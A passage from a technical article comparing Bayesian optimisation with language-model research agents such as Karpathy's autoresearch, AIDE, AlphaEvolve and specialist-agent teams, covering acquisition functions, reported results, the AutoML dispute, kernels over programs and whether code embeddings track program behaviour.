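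$$\int_{-z}^{\infty} \bigl(\mu_n(x) - f^* + \sigma_n(x)\,s\bigr)\,\varphi(s)\,ds = (\mu_n(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma_n(x)\,\varphi(z).$$

This is the expected-improvement formula. The terms $\Phi(z)$ and $\varphi(z)$ appear because a standard normal variable exceeds $-z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, and $s\,\varphi(s)$ integrates to $\varphi(z)$ over $s > -z$. Other utilities give other acquisition functions. For example, if every new record has a utility of 1, regardless of its margin, the same derivation gives the probability of improvement.

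In the profiling example, expected improvement is 0.001 for each blind guess and zero for profiling, so an agent that maximises it would guess. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning doesn't have this problem, because profiling is not a point in $X$.

Jiang and colleagues relaxed the one-step simplification and looked up to four runs ahead by optimising the whole tree of simulated results and follow-up choices at once. Their methods beat ordinary expected improvement on a range of benchmarks, but looking further ahead did not always help. On the eggholder test function, expected improvement closed 63% of the gap between the starting score and the optimum, while looking two runs ahead closed 48%. Longer plans also rely more heavily on the surrogate, because its later predictions depend on earlier predicted results.

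If measurement noise makes scores vary from run to run, the utility $\max y$ can go up because a mediocre candidate had a lucky run, although nothing has improved. A safer utility is the surrogate's best predicted score among the candidates, which discounts luck to the extent that the surrogate estimates the noise correctly.

### Finding the best score and finding the cause

The general problem leaves the utility open, and it need not reward high scores at all. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed to value an experiment by the information it provides. Let $\omega$ be the thing the experimenter wants to know, such as which of several explanations is true, and measure uncertainty about it by the entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. Taking the reduction in entropy as the utility and looking one step ahead gives the expected information gain,

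$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H(\omega \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H(\omega \mid D \cup \{(a, y)\})\bigr].$$

Choosing experiments this way is called Bayesian experimental design. The same quantity equals the uncertainty about the result $y$ minus the average uncertainty about $y$ once $\omega$ is known. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew which explanation was true.

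The two utilities can lead to opposite choices of experiment. Suppose an edit to train.py lowered val_bpb from 0.990 to 0.985, and the improvement is equally likely to have come from faster training steps or from better learning from each batch. Two follow-up runs are possible.

| Next run | val_bpb if the edit saves time | val_bpb if it improves learning | Expected improvement | Expected information gain |
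|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also raise the learning rate slightly | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.002 | 0 bits |
| Stop after the original number of steps | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0 | 1 bit |

Raising the learning rate produces a better model but does not reduce uncertainty about the explanation, whereas stopping early resolves that uncertainty but cannot produce a new best result. Over a long search, the aims of improving the model and finding the explanation partly converge, because knowing that the edit saved time suggests looking for other slow steps. They also coincide if $\omega$ is the location of the best candidate, in which case the information-gain rule is a form of Bayesian optimisation known as entropy search.

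In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) compared language models with a Bayesian optimiser on the task of identifying how a chemical reaction works. In each of 200 simulated reactions, a catalyst turns one substance into another by one of 20 possible mechanisms. In some mechanisms the catalyst first needs activating, and in others it gradually stops working. The agent has five experiments to identify the correct mechanism. For each experiment, it chooses the starting concentrations of three substances, and a simulator returns noisy measurements at six time points. A fitting program then reports how well each of the 20 mechanisms explains all the data so far.

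Three of the ten language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, identified the mechanism more often than both baselines. One baseline was a fixed set of five experiments spread evenly over the possible concentrations. The other was Bayesian optimisation, which did worse than the fixed set. Two more models roughly matched the fixed set, and four came close to the Bayesian optimiser. Qwen3-32B did worse than both baselines.

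Kuroki and colleagues had the optimiser minimise the remaining entropy over the mechanisms, which was the right aim for a task of finding a cause. It probably failed because of its surrogate, a Gaussian process that related three concentrations to an entropy and contained no chemistry. The first two experiments came from a spread-out design, so the optimiser chose only three, each based on two to four data points. The entropy after an experiment also depends on all the experiments before it, so the same concentrations would give different values in round two and round five, but the surrogate treats the value as a fixed property of the concentrations.

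A reference method close to Lindley's rule had the highest accuracy. It simulated every mechanism under each possible experiment and picked the experiment with the largest approximate information gain. Like the language models, it could use the definitions of the mechanisms. In one case, a language model proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because a mechanism that needs an extra molecule of it should stall while the others continue. This reasoning requires a model of how each mechanism behaves, which the Gaussian process did not have. The study does not test whether agents can think of an explanation themselves, since the true mechanism was always on the list.

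### Autoresearch, part by part

Karpathy's project has three main files. The first, prepare.py, downloads the text, trains the tokenizer, supplies batches during training and computes val_bpb. It stays fixed, so every version of the model is evaluated in the same way. The agent edits the second file, train.py, and may change anything in it. The human edits the third, program.md, which contains the agent's instructions in plain English. Karpathy describes writing these instructions as programming a research organisation. The published version of program.md is deliberately minimal.

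One cycle of the search goes like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions, the current train.py and the earlier results, and decides on a change.
2. It edits the file and starts a run, which trains for five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation.
3. It reads the resulting val_bpb.
4. If the score is lower than the incumbent's, the edited script becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version.

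Successful edits accumulate as commits, or saved versions, on a separate branch of the project's version history, according to Karpathy's announcement as quoted by Garry's List. The cycle repeats about a hundred times a night without human involvement.

In terms of the general problem, the world is the val_bpb of every possible train.py on that machine, and the budget is how long the human leaves the agent running. As in Bayesian optimisation, the utility is the best value found, here the lowest val_bpb. The agent differs from Bayesian optimisation in its action set, which contains every edit it can write, and in having no explicit outcome model. Its expectations come from what the language model learned about neural networks in training and from the log of earlier runs, and it never has to state them as probabilities.

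The five-minute limit gives every run the same amount of time, so larger and smaller networks are compared on equal terms. The drawback is that the search finds the best model that can be trained in five minutes on that machine, and scores from different machines are not comparable.

Karpathy's best-known result came from a related set-up that used a 12-layer model from his nanochat project instead of the 8-layer default in train.py. He had already tuned the code by hand. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train that model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

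The test on a larger model strengthens the result. Anyone who picks the best 20 of 700 noisy experiments will pick some lucky ones, and luck on the small model would not carry over to the large one. But the 11% figure does not show how much of the gain required editing code. AI Productivity lists some of the changes. The agent found that a normalisation step in the attention mechanism lacked a multiplier, which left the model's attention too spread out, and that one group of weights had no regularisation. It also widened an attention window that Karpathy had forgotten to tune, and corrected the settings of AdamW and the weight-decay schedule. Adding the multiplier required new code, but the window and the AdamW settings are ordinary hyperparameters that a Bayesian optimiser could have tuned if someone had included them in its search space.

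In a second round, the agent made changes that an automatic tuner could not, as achierius and karpathy (2026) discussed on the forum Hacker News. Karpathy had changed program.md to tell the agent to look for ideas in another project, a collection of speed improvements to a GPT-2-style training script. Much of the agent's work was still tuning, but it also wrote new architectural components. Some of them helped, including two called the smear gate and the backout skip connection. Training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

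### A wider choice of actions and a cruder way of choosing

Autoresearch's acceptance rule is plain hill climbing. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) uses this rule in its own version of the loop, keeping a change if val_bpb is lower than the current best and discarding it otherwise. The decision does not depend on the size of the gain, the noise or the number of runs left.

Hill climbing can discard a good idea that needs a second change to work. For example, it may reject a switch from Muon to AdamW because the learning rate was left at Muon's value. A capable agent can avoid this by making both changes at once or by returning to the idea later, but hill climbing does not require it to do either.

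The two methods also use failed runs differently. In Bayesian optimisation, a bad score changes the predictions for every nearby candidate. In the learning-rate example, the poor run at 0.1 raised the prediction for 0.001. After a failed run in autoresearch, the script is unchanged and the failure is recorded only in the log, so its effect depends on how well the language model uses that entry.

Some language models make poor use of the record of earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues tested LLAMBO, which replaces the Gaussian process with a language model but still uses an acquisition function to choose the next experiment. Its two versions had the complete record, yet 48% and 61% of their runs ran out of memory, about the same as random search. The language model was Qwen3.5-27B, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may well do better.

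An agent's instructions can include something like an acquisition function. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that searches for ways to speed up language-model training. The agent is instructed to rank candidate changes by expected gain and confidence, which it estimates from its diagnosis of the current bottleneck, a catalogue of known techniques, the record of past runs and the source code. Fixed checks outside the agent determine which measurements count and which candidate leads. Expected gain and confidence correspond roughly to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in a surrogate. But a Gaussian process calculates $\sigma$ by a known formula, while a language model's stated confidence can be wrong in ways that no formula exposes.

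An explicit uncertainty estimate is only as good as the model that produces it, as the Bayesian optimiser's failure in the chemistry study suggests. But it can be checked against later results and used in calculations. An agent without such an estimate has to judge, rather than calculate, whether a doubtful idea deserves one of its last ten runs.

The agent's broader action set partly makes up for this, because some actions produce information instead of a score. The ATTUNE agent profiles a run when the bottleneck is unclear, as the ideal policy did in the four-function example. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on the later stages of training language models, several agents work from a shared history of requests, model checkpoints, measurements and notes. Their actions include training jobs, evaluations and work on the data.

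A language model can also choose experiments from a fixed set of actions. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies the loop to spacecraft control, the agent may only assign new values to settings that already exist in the file, and only a human can add a new kind of setting. The agent is then a policy from the history to the next configuration, and competes directly with random search and Bayesian optimisation over the same set. The agent searches using single noisy measurements, but any claim about a configuration has to concern its average score, so a separate audit must confirm each result before anyone relies on it.

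Other systems let the search alter its own rules. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, an outer language model can unfreeze settings and give the inner loop new guidance every five experiments, but it cannot change the acceptance rule. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a larger change, made during a search for better ways to train a 30-billion-parameter model. The controlling agent concluded that the measurement for the model's weakest subject area had stopped being informative, and changed the objective the other agents were maximising. In the general problem, this amounts to changing $u$ partway through the search, which an ordinary Bayesian optimiser cannot do. The evidence comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

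### Trees, archives and teams

Autoresearch has one current script, so its search follows a single path. AIDE, an agent from the company Weco AI that writes machine-learning programs, keeps all its scripts in a tree. It begins with several independent drafts. Each later step repairs a script that crashed or improves one that works, usually the best so far, and the new script becomes a branch of the old one. A fixed rule picks the script to work on, and the language model writes the change. If one line of edits stops helping, the other drafts are still available.

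AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, and ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later that year, use evolutionary search. They keep an archive of programs and repeatedly choose a parent from it, favouring high scores without always taking the best. A language model receives the parent and other successful programs and writes a modified version, which enters the archive after an automatic evaluation. Both systems divide the archive into separate populations so that descendants of one early success do not fill the whole archive.

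An archive keeps ideas that hill climbing would discard. The script with AdamW and the wrong learning rate could stay in the archive with a mediocre score until a later edit corrected the rate. However, using runs on mediocre parents leaves fewer for improving the incumbent.

ShinkaEvolve does include an explicit measure of uncertainty, but about language models rather than programs. It chooses which of several models writes the next edit using a rule similar to the upper confidence bound, which favours models that have done well or have been used less often. It also rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones.

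*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a loop in which each agent in a team covers one part of the training program, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the data. Before proposing an edit, an agent consults a shared record for the current best program, its own recent trials and those of agents with neighbouring specialities. The record includes the hypothesis behind each trial, a summary of the code change, the timing and the reason for any crash, so the agents learn more from a run than its score. An evaluator that the agents cannot edit measures the results.

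The agents ran 1,197 trials across three tasks, and people did not choose, repair or rescore any of them. Only 45 trials set a new record, a success rate of just under 4%, close to the 3% in Karpathy's experiment.

| Task | Start | Best result | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (val_bpb of a compact language model, lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 |
| NanoChat-D12 (score on a set of language tests, higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 |
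| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (seconds to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy, lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 |

Part of the large gain on NanoChat-D12 came from a sequence of edits in which later ones built on an earlier one. One agent found that the model's attention pattern required a slow routine, and switched to a pattern that allowed a faster one. Later proposals used the time saved to train on more text, and the score rose. The slow routine was a property of the code, so an optimiser that could change only numerical settings might not have revealed it.

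Ning and colleagues also tested which parts of the arrangement mattered, running each version once on Parameter Golf for 200 trials. Ten specialists lowered val_bpb by 0.0079, ten agents without assigned roles by 0.0065, and a single agent by 0.0056. Without the shared record, the reduction was 0.0036. The difference between the ten specialists and the ten agents without roles is small enough that a repeat might reverse it. The shared record seems to matter more, since the run without it produced three valid improvements, compared with 16 for the specialists.

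Even so, the agents without the record achieved almost half of the full gain. A Gaussian process without a history makes the same prediction everywhere, so Bayesian optimisation without one is no better than random search. A language model can already predict from its training which changes tend to help. The agents without the record may still have had some feedback, because an agent may submit several trials in one session, but prior knowledge probably accounts for most of their gain.

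Researchers disagree about whether to assign roles at all. *A-Train* (November 2026) argues that built-in human heuristics can restrict an agent's actions and limit the speed-ups it finds. It gives one agent a goal and feedback, and lets it decide what to investigate and how to proceed. Each new search also starts with a library of verified edits from earlier searches, so part of the history carries over between problems.

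| Method | Open to change | Fixed beforehand | What the next candidate builds on | How the search chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, standard form | values of the listed hyperparameters | the list, the ranges, the program and the score | all past scores, through the surrogate | highest value of the acquisition function |
| autoresearch | everything in train.py | prepare.py, five minutes of training, val_bpb | the incumbent script and the log | the agent's judgement, then keep if better |
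| AIDE | the whole script | the task, the data and the score | one script from the tree | a fixed rule picks the script, the model writes the edit |
| AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve | the parts of a program that the user marks | the evaluator and the rest of the program | a parent and other programs from the archive | a weighted random draw, then the model writes the edit |
| Specialist agents of Ning and colleagues | the training program, including data handling | the evaluator, the limits and the roles | the best program and selected past trials | each agent's judgement within its role |

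### The AutoML dispute

Kahn reports that soon after Karpathy published autoresearch, critics objected that he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a field that has automated the design and tuning of machine-learning models for years. AutoML includes Bayesian optimisation of hyperparameters and neural architecture search, which looks for good network designs. Kahn also reports Karpathy's reply that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has access to the internet.

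The critics have a good case about the loop. AutoML systems have always proposed a candidate, trained it, measured it and used the result. Many of the agent's successful changes were also ordinary tuning. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research on agents with the same pattern: in MLGym-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, the gains often came from better hyperparameters rather than new algorithms or architectures.

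Karpathy's reply concerns what each method can propose. A conventional architecture search combines building blocks that researchers listed in advance, so it could have produced the smear gate only if someone had already listed it. His agent found the idea in another project and wrote the code. Ning and colleagues counted 157 of 1,197 trials (13%) in which agents worked on the architecture. They regard this as a lower bound on structural changes, because agents with other specialities sometimes rewrote parts of the program too.

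Before 2026, AutoML had already searched over programs as well as fixed lists. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The new element in 2026 was a proposer that can draw on the literature and make a sensible change to a working 630-line script, which random mutation would nearly always break.

In his reply, Karpathy also compares autoresearch only with architecture search. Hyperparameter optimisers are a stronger baseline, and on train.py the best of them narrowly outscored the code-editing agents that Ferreira and colleagues tested. The evidence supports his claim that the agent can make changes older systems could not, but not the broader suggestion that older methods are no longer worth comparing with.

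### Bayesian optimisation on any set with a kernel

Calling Bayesian optimisation a special case is open to a mathematical objection. The formulas for the surrogate's mean and variance use a candidate $x$ only through the kernel values $k(x, x')$, so $x$ could be a molecule, a network diagram or a complete program instead of a list of numbers, as long as the kernel is valid. A kernel is valid if, for any finite set of candidates, the table $\mathbf{K}$ of kernel values is symmetric and never implies a negative variance.

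A valid kernel over programs is easy to construct. One way is to convert each version of train.py into a list of numbers, for instance with a neural network trained on code, and apply the squared-exponential kernel to those lists. Expected improvement is then defined for every possible edit. An ordinary numerical optimiser could not search all programs for the edit that maximises it, but a language model could write a hundred edits, which could then be ranked by expected improvement.

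The objection is correct, and it limits what "special case" can mean. Standard practice and most software use a fixed list of hyperparameters, but the mathematics does not require one. The phrase also describes the problem rather than the algorithm. An agent that may change only the 14 hyperparameters of train.py faces the same restricted problem as a Bayesian optimiser, but it still uses a language model to choose their values.

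A kernel can be valid but useless. For example, let $k(x, x')$ be 1 if two programs are identical and 0 otherwise. This kernel meets the mathematical conditions, but running one program gives no information about any other. Every untried edit then has the same predicted score and uncertainty, so expected improvement is equal for all of them. A kernel over programs helps the search only if the programs it treats as similar get similar scores.

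## Smoothness, and why similar programs need not score alike

A Gaussian process can predict the score of an untried candidate only because the kernel correlates that score with the scores of candidates that have already run. If two candidates' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ under the kernel, a noise-free run of one removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance in the prediction for the other. With the squared-exponential kernel, this fraction is 78% at a distance of half a length-scale, 37% at one length-scale and 2% at two. A single run therefore reduces uncertainty about candidates within roughly one length-scale, and barely changes it for the rest of the search space.

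### What a length-scale assumes

A length-scale is a distance in the units of the hyperparameter. If $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate and $\ell = 1$, the scores of two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten have a correlation of 0.61. If $\ell = 0.1$, learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 are three length-scales apart, so a run at one gives practically no information about the other.

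The Matérn 5/2 kernel, the common alternative, depends on the distance $r$ between two candidates as follows:

$$k(r) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}\right).$$

Two points one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.52 under the Matérn kernel, close to the squared-exponential's 0.61. The larger difference is that curves can bend more abruptly under the Matérn kernel.

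Both kernels assume that the correlation between two candidates' scores depends only on how far apart the candidates are. This assumption fails for learning rates, because the score tends to change slowly at low rates and then drop steeply where training collapses, so no single length-scale suits the whole range.

If the length-scale is too short, each run gives almost no information about nearby points, and the search behaves much like random search. If it is too long, the predictions are overconfident. Suppose the true length-scale is 0.5, the model uses 2, and we want to predict a score at distance 1 from the only run so far. The model reports a standard deviation of 0.47, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.24, about 2.6 times as large. An optimiser with this model can abandon a good region because of one poor run nearby.

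Most software uses one of the two kernels by default. Suwandi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE*, had a language model propose new kernels during the search by adding and multiplying six standard ones. At each step, they weighed each kernel's fit to the earlier results against the expected improvement from the run chosen using it. They report that this consistently beat a fixed kernel and several other adaptive methods on tasks that included tuning five kinds of machine-learning model on 12 data sets. The default kernels can apparently be improved on even when every candidate is a list of numbers.

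### The cost of dimension

Suppose each hyperparameter has a length-scale of a quarter of its range. Dividing each axis into four then gives cells one length-scale wide, and a rough map of the objective needs a run in each. Two hyperparameters make $4^2 = 16$ cells, which train.py could cover in 80 minutes. Fourteen make

$$4^{14} = 268{,}435{,}456$$

cells, or about 2,550 years of five-minute runs.

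*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites classic results in which regret grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and notes that naive implementations can do worse than random search above ten dimensions. But TPE clearly beat random search on the 14 hyperparameters of train.py.

One reason is that few hyperparameters usually matter, as Bergstra and Bengio found. If only three of the 14 have a short length-scale, the count falls to $4^3 = 64$ cells. Effects are also partly separable. If the score were a sum of 14 curves, one per hyperparameter, 56 cells would cover all of them, because the effect of weight decay would be the same at every depth. Real objectives are less separable than that, since the best learning rate shifts with the batch size. The search also only has to find a good region, not map the whole space,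 and it can start from defaults that already work.

For years, specialists built such assumptions into elaborate methods that modelled the objective as a sum of parts, looked for a few important dimensions, or searched only near the best point found so far. Recent work has favoured the simpler approach of making the length-scales grow with the square root of the number of dimensions $D$. Two random points in a unit cube are typically $\sqrt{D/6}$ apart. With a length-scale $\ell$ of 0.25, the correlation at that distance is 0.07 in two dimensions and about 8 in a billion in 14, so a typical run carries almost no information about a typical candidate. Raising $\ell$ to 0.66 in 14 dimensions brings the correlation back to 0.07.

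With this change, a plain Gaussian process and a version of expected improvement do well on problems of 60 to 6,392 dimensions. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) compared this combination with five other advanced methods on six such problems, usually with 1,000 evaluations. They question whether there is enough evidence that any more complex method does better. Restricting the search to a region around the best point found so far did not improve results on the problems they tried. The rankings were less stable on three synthetic test functions, with a different method performing best on each.

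Doumont and colleagues (2025) replaced the curved surrogate with a linear one. An ordinary linear model always sends the search to the edge of the space, because its predictions and its uncertainty both grow towards the boundary. When they projected the candidates onto a sphere, which has no edge, the linear model matched the best existing methods. With only about as many runs as dimensions, there is barely enough data to fit a flat plane near one point, so there is little data to fit a more flexible model. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, likewise found that local search suits these problems better. They traced many earlier failures to the way programs initialised the Gaussian process, which left the numerical optimiser with gradients close to zero.

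Many dimensions are therefore less of an obstacle than they once seemed, as long as the score changes slowly along them. With programs, the difficulty is finding any measure of distance over which the score changes slowly.

### A sign flip and a renaming

The simplest distance between two programs is the number of characters or lines that differ. Consider a simplified version of the rule that updates the weights:

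`w = w - lr * g`

Here `g` is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and `lr` is the learning rate. Changing the minus to a plus alters only one character in a 630-line script, but every training step then makes the model worse. Renaming every variable changes most of the script's lines but leaves val_bpb unchanged, apart from noise.

Suppose a kernel based on this distance gives the incumbent and its sign-flipped copy a correlation of 0.99. Their scores should then differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If they differ by three, the gap is about 21 times the predicted size. Refitting can account for this gap only by treating it as noise or by shortening the length-scale until the two programs are nearly uncorrelated. With a length-scale that short, the score of any other edit also gives almost no information about its neighbours.

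The renamed copy lies so far from the incumbent that their correlation is close to zero, and the prediction for the copy returns to the prior. With a prior mean of zero, a standard deviation of one and an incumbent at 1, as in the earlier learning-rate example, the copy has an expected improvement of 0.083. Running the copy would yield no improvement, yet it ranks above the learning rate 0.001, a new experiment with an expected improvement of 0.073.

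### Edits that help only together

Even a good measure of distance between programs would not determine how the effects of edits combine. Switching from Muon to AdamW and changing the learning rate may each look bad alone, yet the two changes together could beat the original. A model that adds up separate effects would predict that the pair is worse than either edit alone.

A kernel that multiplies similarities can represent such an interaction, but the search still needs data to find it. Twenty possible edits make 190 pairs. Testing the original script, each edit alone and each pair takes 211 runs, or about 18 hours with train.py. The 20 edits can be combined in more than a million ways. Hyperparameters also interact, but most of them have an order, so a result at one learning rate helps predict the result at the next. Knowing that AdamW needs a lower learning rate does not help predict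 how a new attention routine will interact with the depth.

### How rugged program landscapes are

Researchers who study evolutionary search call the pattern of scores over a search space a fitness landscape, and a rugged one has many separate peaks. The standard measurement takes a random walk of small changes, records the score $f(s_t)$ at each step, and computes the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) gives it as

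$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(s_t)f(s_{t+k})] - \mathbb{E}[f(s_t)]\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_{t+k})]}{\mathrm{var}(f(s_t))}, \qquad \tau = -\frac{1}{\ln\rho(1)}.$$

The correlation length $\tau$ acts as a length-scale, measured in edits. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, $\tau$ is 9.5 edits. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) uses a correlation of 0.15 as the border between smooth and hard landscapes of neural networks. At that value, $\tau$ is about half an edit, so a score is almost useless for predicting the next one.

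Whether similar programs score alike depends on what counts as a small change. *ReEvo* (2024) defines a program's neighbours as the programs a language model is likely to write when given that program, which is a reasonable choice for studying an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, also linked each program to its descendants, because there is no well-defined distance between algorithms. They ran searches of up to 2,000 evaluations on six tasks and found rugged landscapes with many peaks. In the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. In a curve-fitting task, 98% were far from the best, because small changes to a formula often changed its score a great deal. The searches used older language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and stronger models may propose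 edits that break less.

*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and Fast, 2012) reports that over 30% of random mutations to 22 programs did not affect whether the programs passed their tests. Many small edits leave a program's score unchanged while others change it sharply, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

Performance can be rugged across a fixed list of settings too. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) examined how the performance of existing software varied with its options, and found many local peaks and only weak correlation between the closest configurations. None of these studies measured edits to a language model's training script, so we can only infer how rugged train.py is.

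### Kernels for strings, trees and graphs

Defenders of Bayesian optimisation can accept all this and reply that it only rules out bad distances. A kernel does not need real-valued inputs, only a valid similarity that goes with similar scores, and researchers were building kernels for structured objects long before large language models. Many of these kernels count shared parts. If $c_s(x)$ is the number of times part $s$ occurs in object $x$, then

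$$k(x, x') = \sum_s c_s(x)\,c_s(x')$$

is always valid, because it is an ordinary dot product between two lists of counts. In a string kernel, the parts are sequences of characters or words. In a tree kernel, they are branches of the program's syntax tree, and in a graph kernel, they are small patterns in a diagram such as the layout of a network.

Take the simplest string kernel, which counts single symbols, and scale it so that a line has a similarity of 1 with itself.

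| Line | Effect on training | Similarity to the original | Similarity after standardising names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `w = w - lr * g` | original | 1 | 1 |
| `w = w + lr * g` | ruins it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| `a = a - b * c`, renamed throughout | none | 0.33 | 1 |

Replacing each name with a number, in order of first appearance, completely fixes the renaming problem but doesn't help with the sign flip. Counting longer sequences or branches would separate the first two lines more, but because the counts contain no information about what a minus sign does, it would do the same for a harmless change of operator elsewhere, such as in a progress message.

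Comparing programs by their behaviour would avoid both errors. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) defines the similarity of two programs by how they behave on randomly drawn tests, and proves that this gives a valid kernel. However, the programs have to be run before they can be compared. This takes milliseconds for a function that sorts a list, but the behaviour that matters in train.py is how well the model learns, which is slow to measure and is what the surrogate is meant to predict.

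Another approach, from chemistry, was to learn the space itself. Materzok (2026), in *Output-Space Search*, cites a 2018 system that turned molecules into points in a continuous space, searched that space for points with better scores, and decoded them back into molecules. In that system, a neural network learned the measure of similarity that researchers had previously written by hand.

### Gaussian processes over embeddings of code

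Large pretrained models now provide such spaces ready-made. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and its training places related texts close together. *AI-for-Science Low-Code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) applies a Gaussian process to embeddings of programs, produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It uses the squared-exponential kernel, $k = \exp\bigl(-d^2/(2\ell^2)\bigr)$, where $d$ is now the distance between the embeddings of two programs.

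A language model writes 20 programs per round. The system tests all 20 in the first round and five in each later round. To choose the five, it computes the predicted mean and variance from the programs scored so far, then ranks untested programs by the acquisition function $\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$, an upper confidence bound with $\kappa$ in place of $\sqrt{\beta_n}$.

The complete system raised the share of subproblems solved on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 31.3% to 42.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 24.1% to 37.2% with GPT-4o, when the models received no background knowledge. These results do not show how much the Gaussian process contributed, because the system also rewrites its own tests and prompts, and Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of removing only the adversarial tests. The Gaussian process also had little data, since with the default limit of three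 rounds it bases its choices on 20 and then 25 scored programs.

### Whether embeddings follow behaviour

*CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity in programming, checks how far harmless edits move a program's embedding, measured by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way. For comparison, programs that different language models wrote for the same problems were 0.0813 apart on average. The last column converts each distance into the correlation that a squared-exponential kernel would give, with $\ell$ chosen so that a distance of 0.0813 gives 0.61.

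| Change | Distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 0.0008 | 0.995 |
| Change the formatting | 0.0045 | 0.97 |
| Add a short comment | 0.0075 | 0.95 |
| Lengthen the comments from 184 to 801 characters | 0.0333 | 0.81 |
| Use another language model's program | 0.0813 | 0.61 |

Renaming one variable barely changes the measured similarity, which is an improvement on counting symbols, but comments are more of a problem. After a program has been run, the Gaussian process would still assign a standard deviation of 0.58 to the score of the same program with longer comments, as if over half the original uncertainty remained.

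Small edits that break a program are harder to detect. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tests whether embedding models place a task description closer to the correct program than to copies with a deliberately inserted bug. At least one buggy copy was closer in 66.8% of 938 queries with Gemini Embedding 2, and in 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Those figures are high partly because a query can have several buggy copies. In single comparisons, the buggy copy was closer 44.3% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) reports that an older model, CodeBERT, gave functions with a security flaw and their harmless counterparts an average cosine similarity of 0.9988. A kernel over such embeddings would rate the programs before and after the sign flip as nearly identical.

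Choosing a better embedding model may not be enough, because there seems to be a trade-off. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on competition entries and short functions, and found that models that retained more about how a program was written tended to be worse at grouping programs by what they do. Models equally good at retrieving programs could also react very differently to the same harmless rewrite. A survey table in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists a similar finding from 2022, that syntax and names are easy to recover from a model's internal representations of code, while semantic equivalence is harder.

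### Searching for programs in three dimensions

Materzok tested Bayesian optimisation in a space of programs. Each program was a single short function that drew a pattern on a 16-by-16 board. An evaluator used the pattern as the starting position for three cellular automata, including Conway's Game of Life, and scored how varied and active the result was. To build the space, Materzok embedded 188 programs and reduced the embeddings to three coordinates. Materzok then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write programs near any requested point. About two-thirds of the time, its programs were within 0.05 of the requested point on all three coordinates.

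The optimiser fitted a Gaussian process to scores over the three coordinates, requested the point with the highest expected improvement, and updated on the coordinates of the best program it got back.

| Source of programs | Scored programs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Original library | 188 | 0.371 |
| Random requests | 13,752 | 0.381 |
| Bayesian optimisation, three repetitions | 2,000 each | median 0.384, highest 0.395 |

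Bayesian optimisation matched or beat the random requests in every repetition, using about a seventh as many programs. But the margin is small, and 1,375 of each 2,000 programs came from a starting set rather than from the optimiser's choices. The result in the table is from the best of six variants, whose medians ranged from 0.373 to 0.384. High scores lay in what Materzok calls "localized pockets", so the objective was not very smooth even in a space built for these programs. Spaces fitted to general collections of code had worked less well because their coordinates captured differences that were irrelevant to the task or not allowed in it.

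### Training the embedding on the scores

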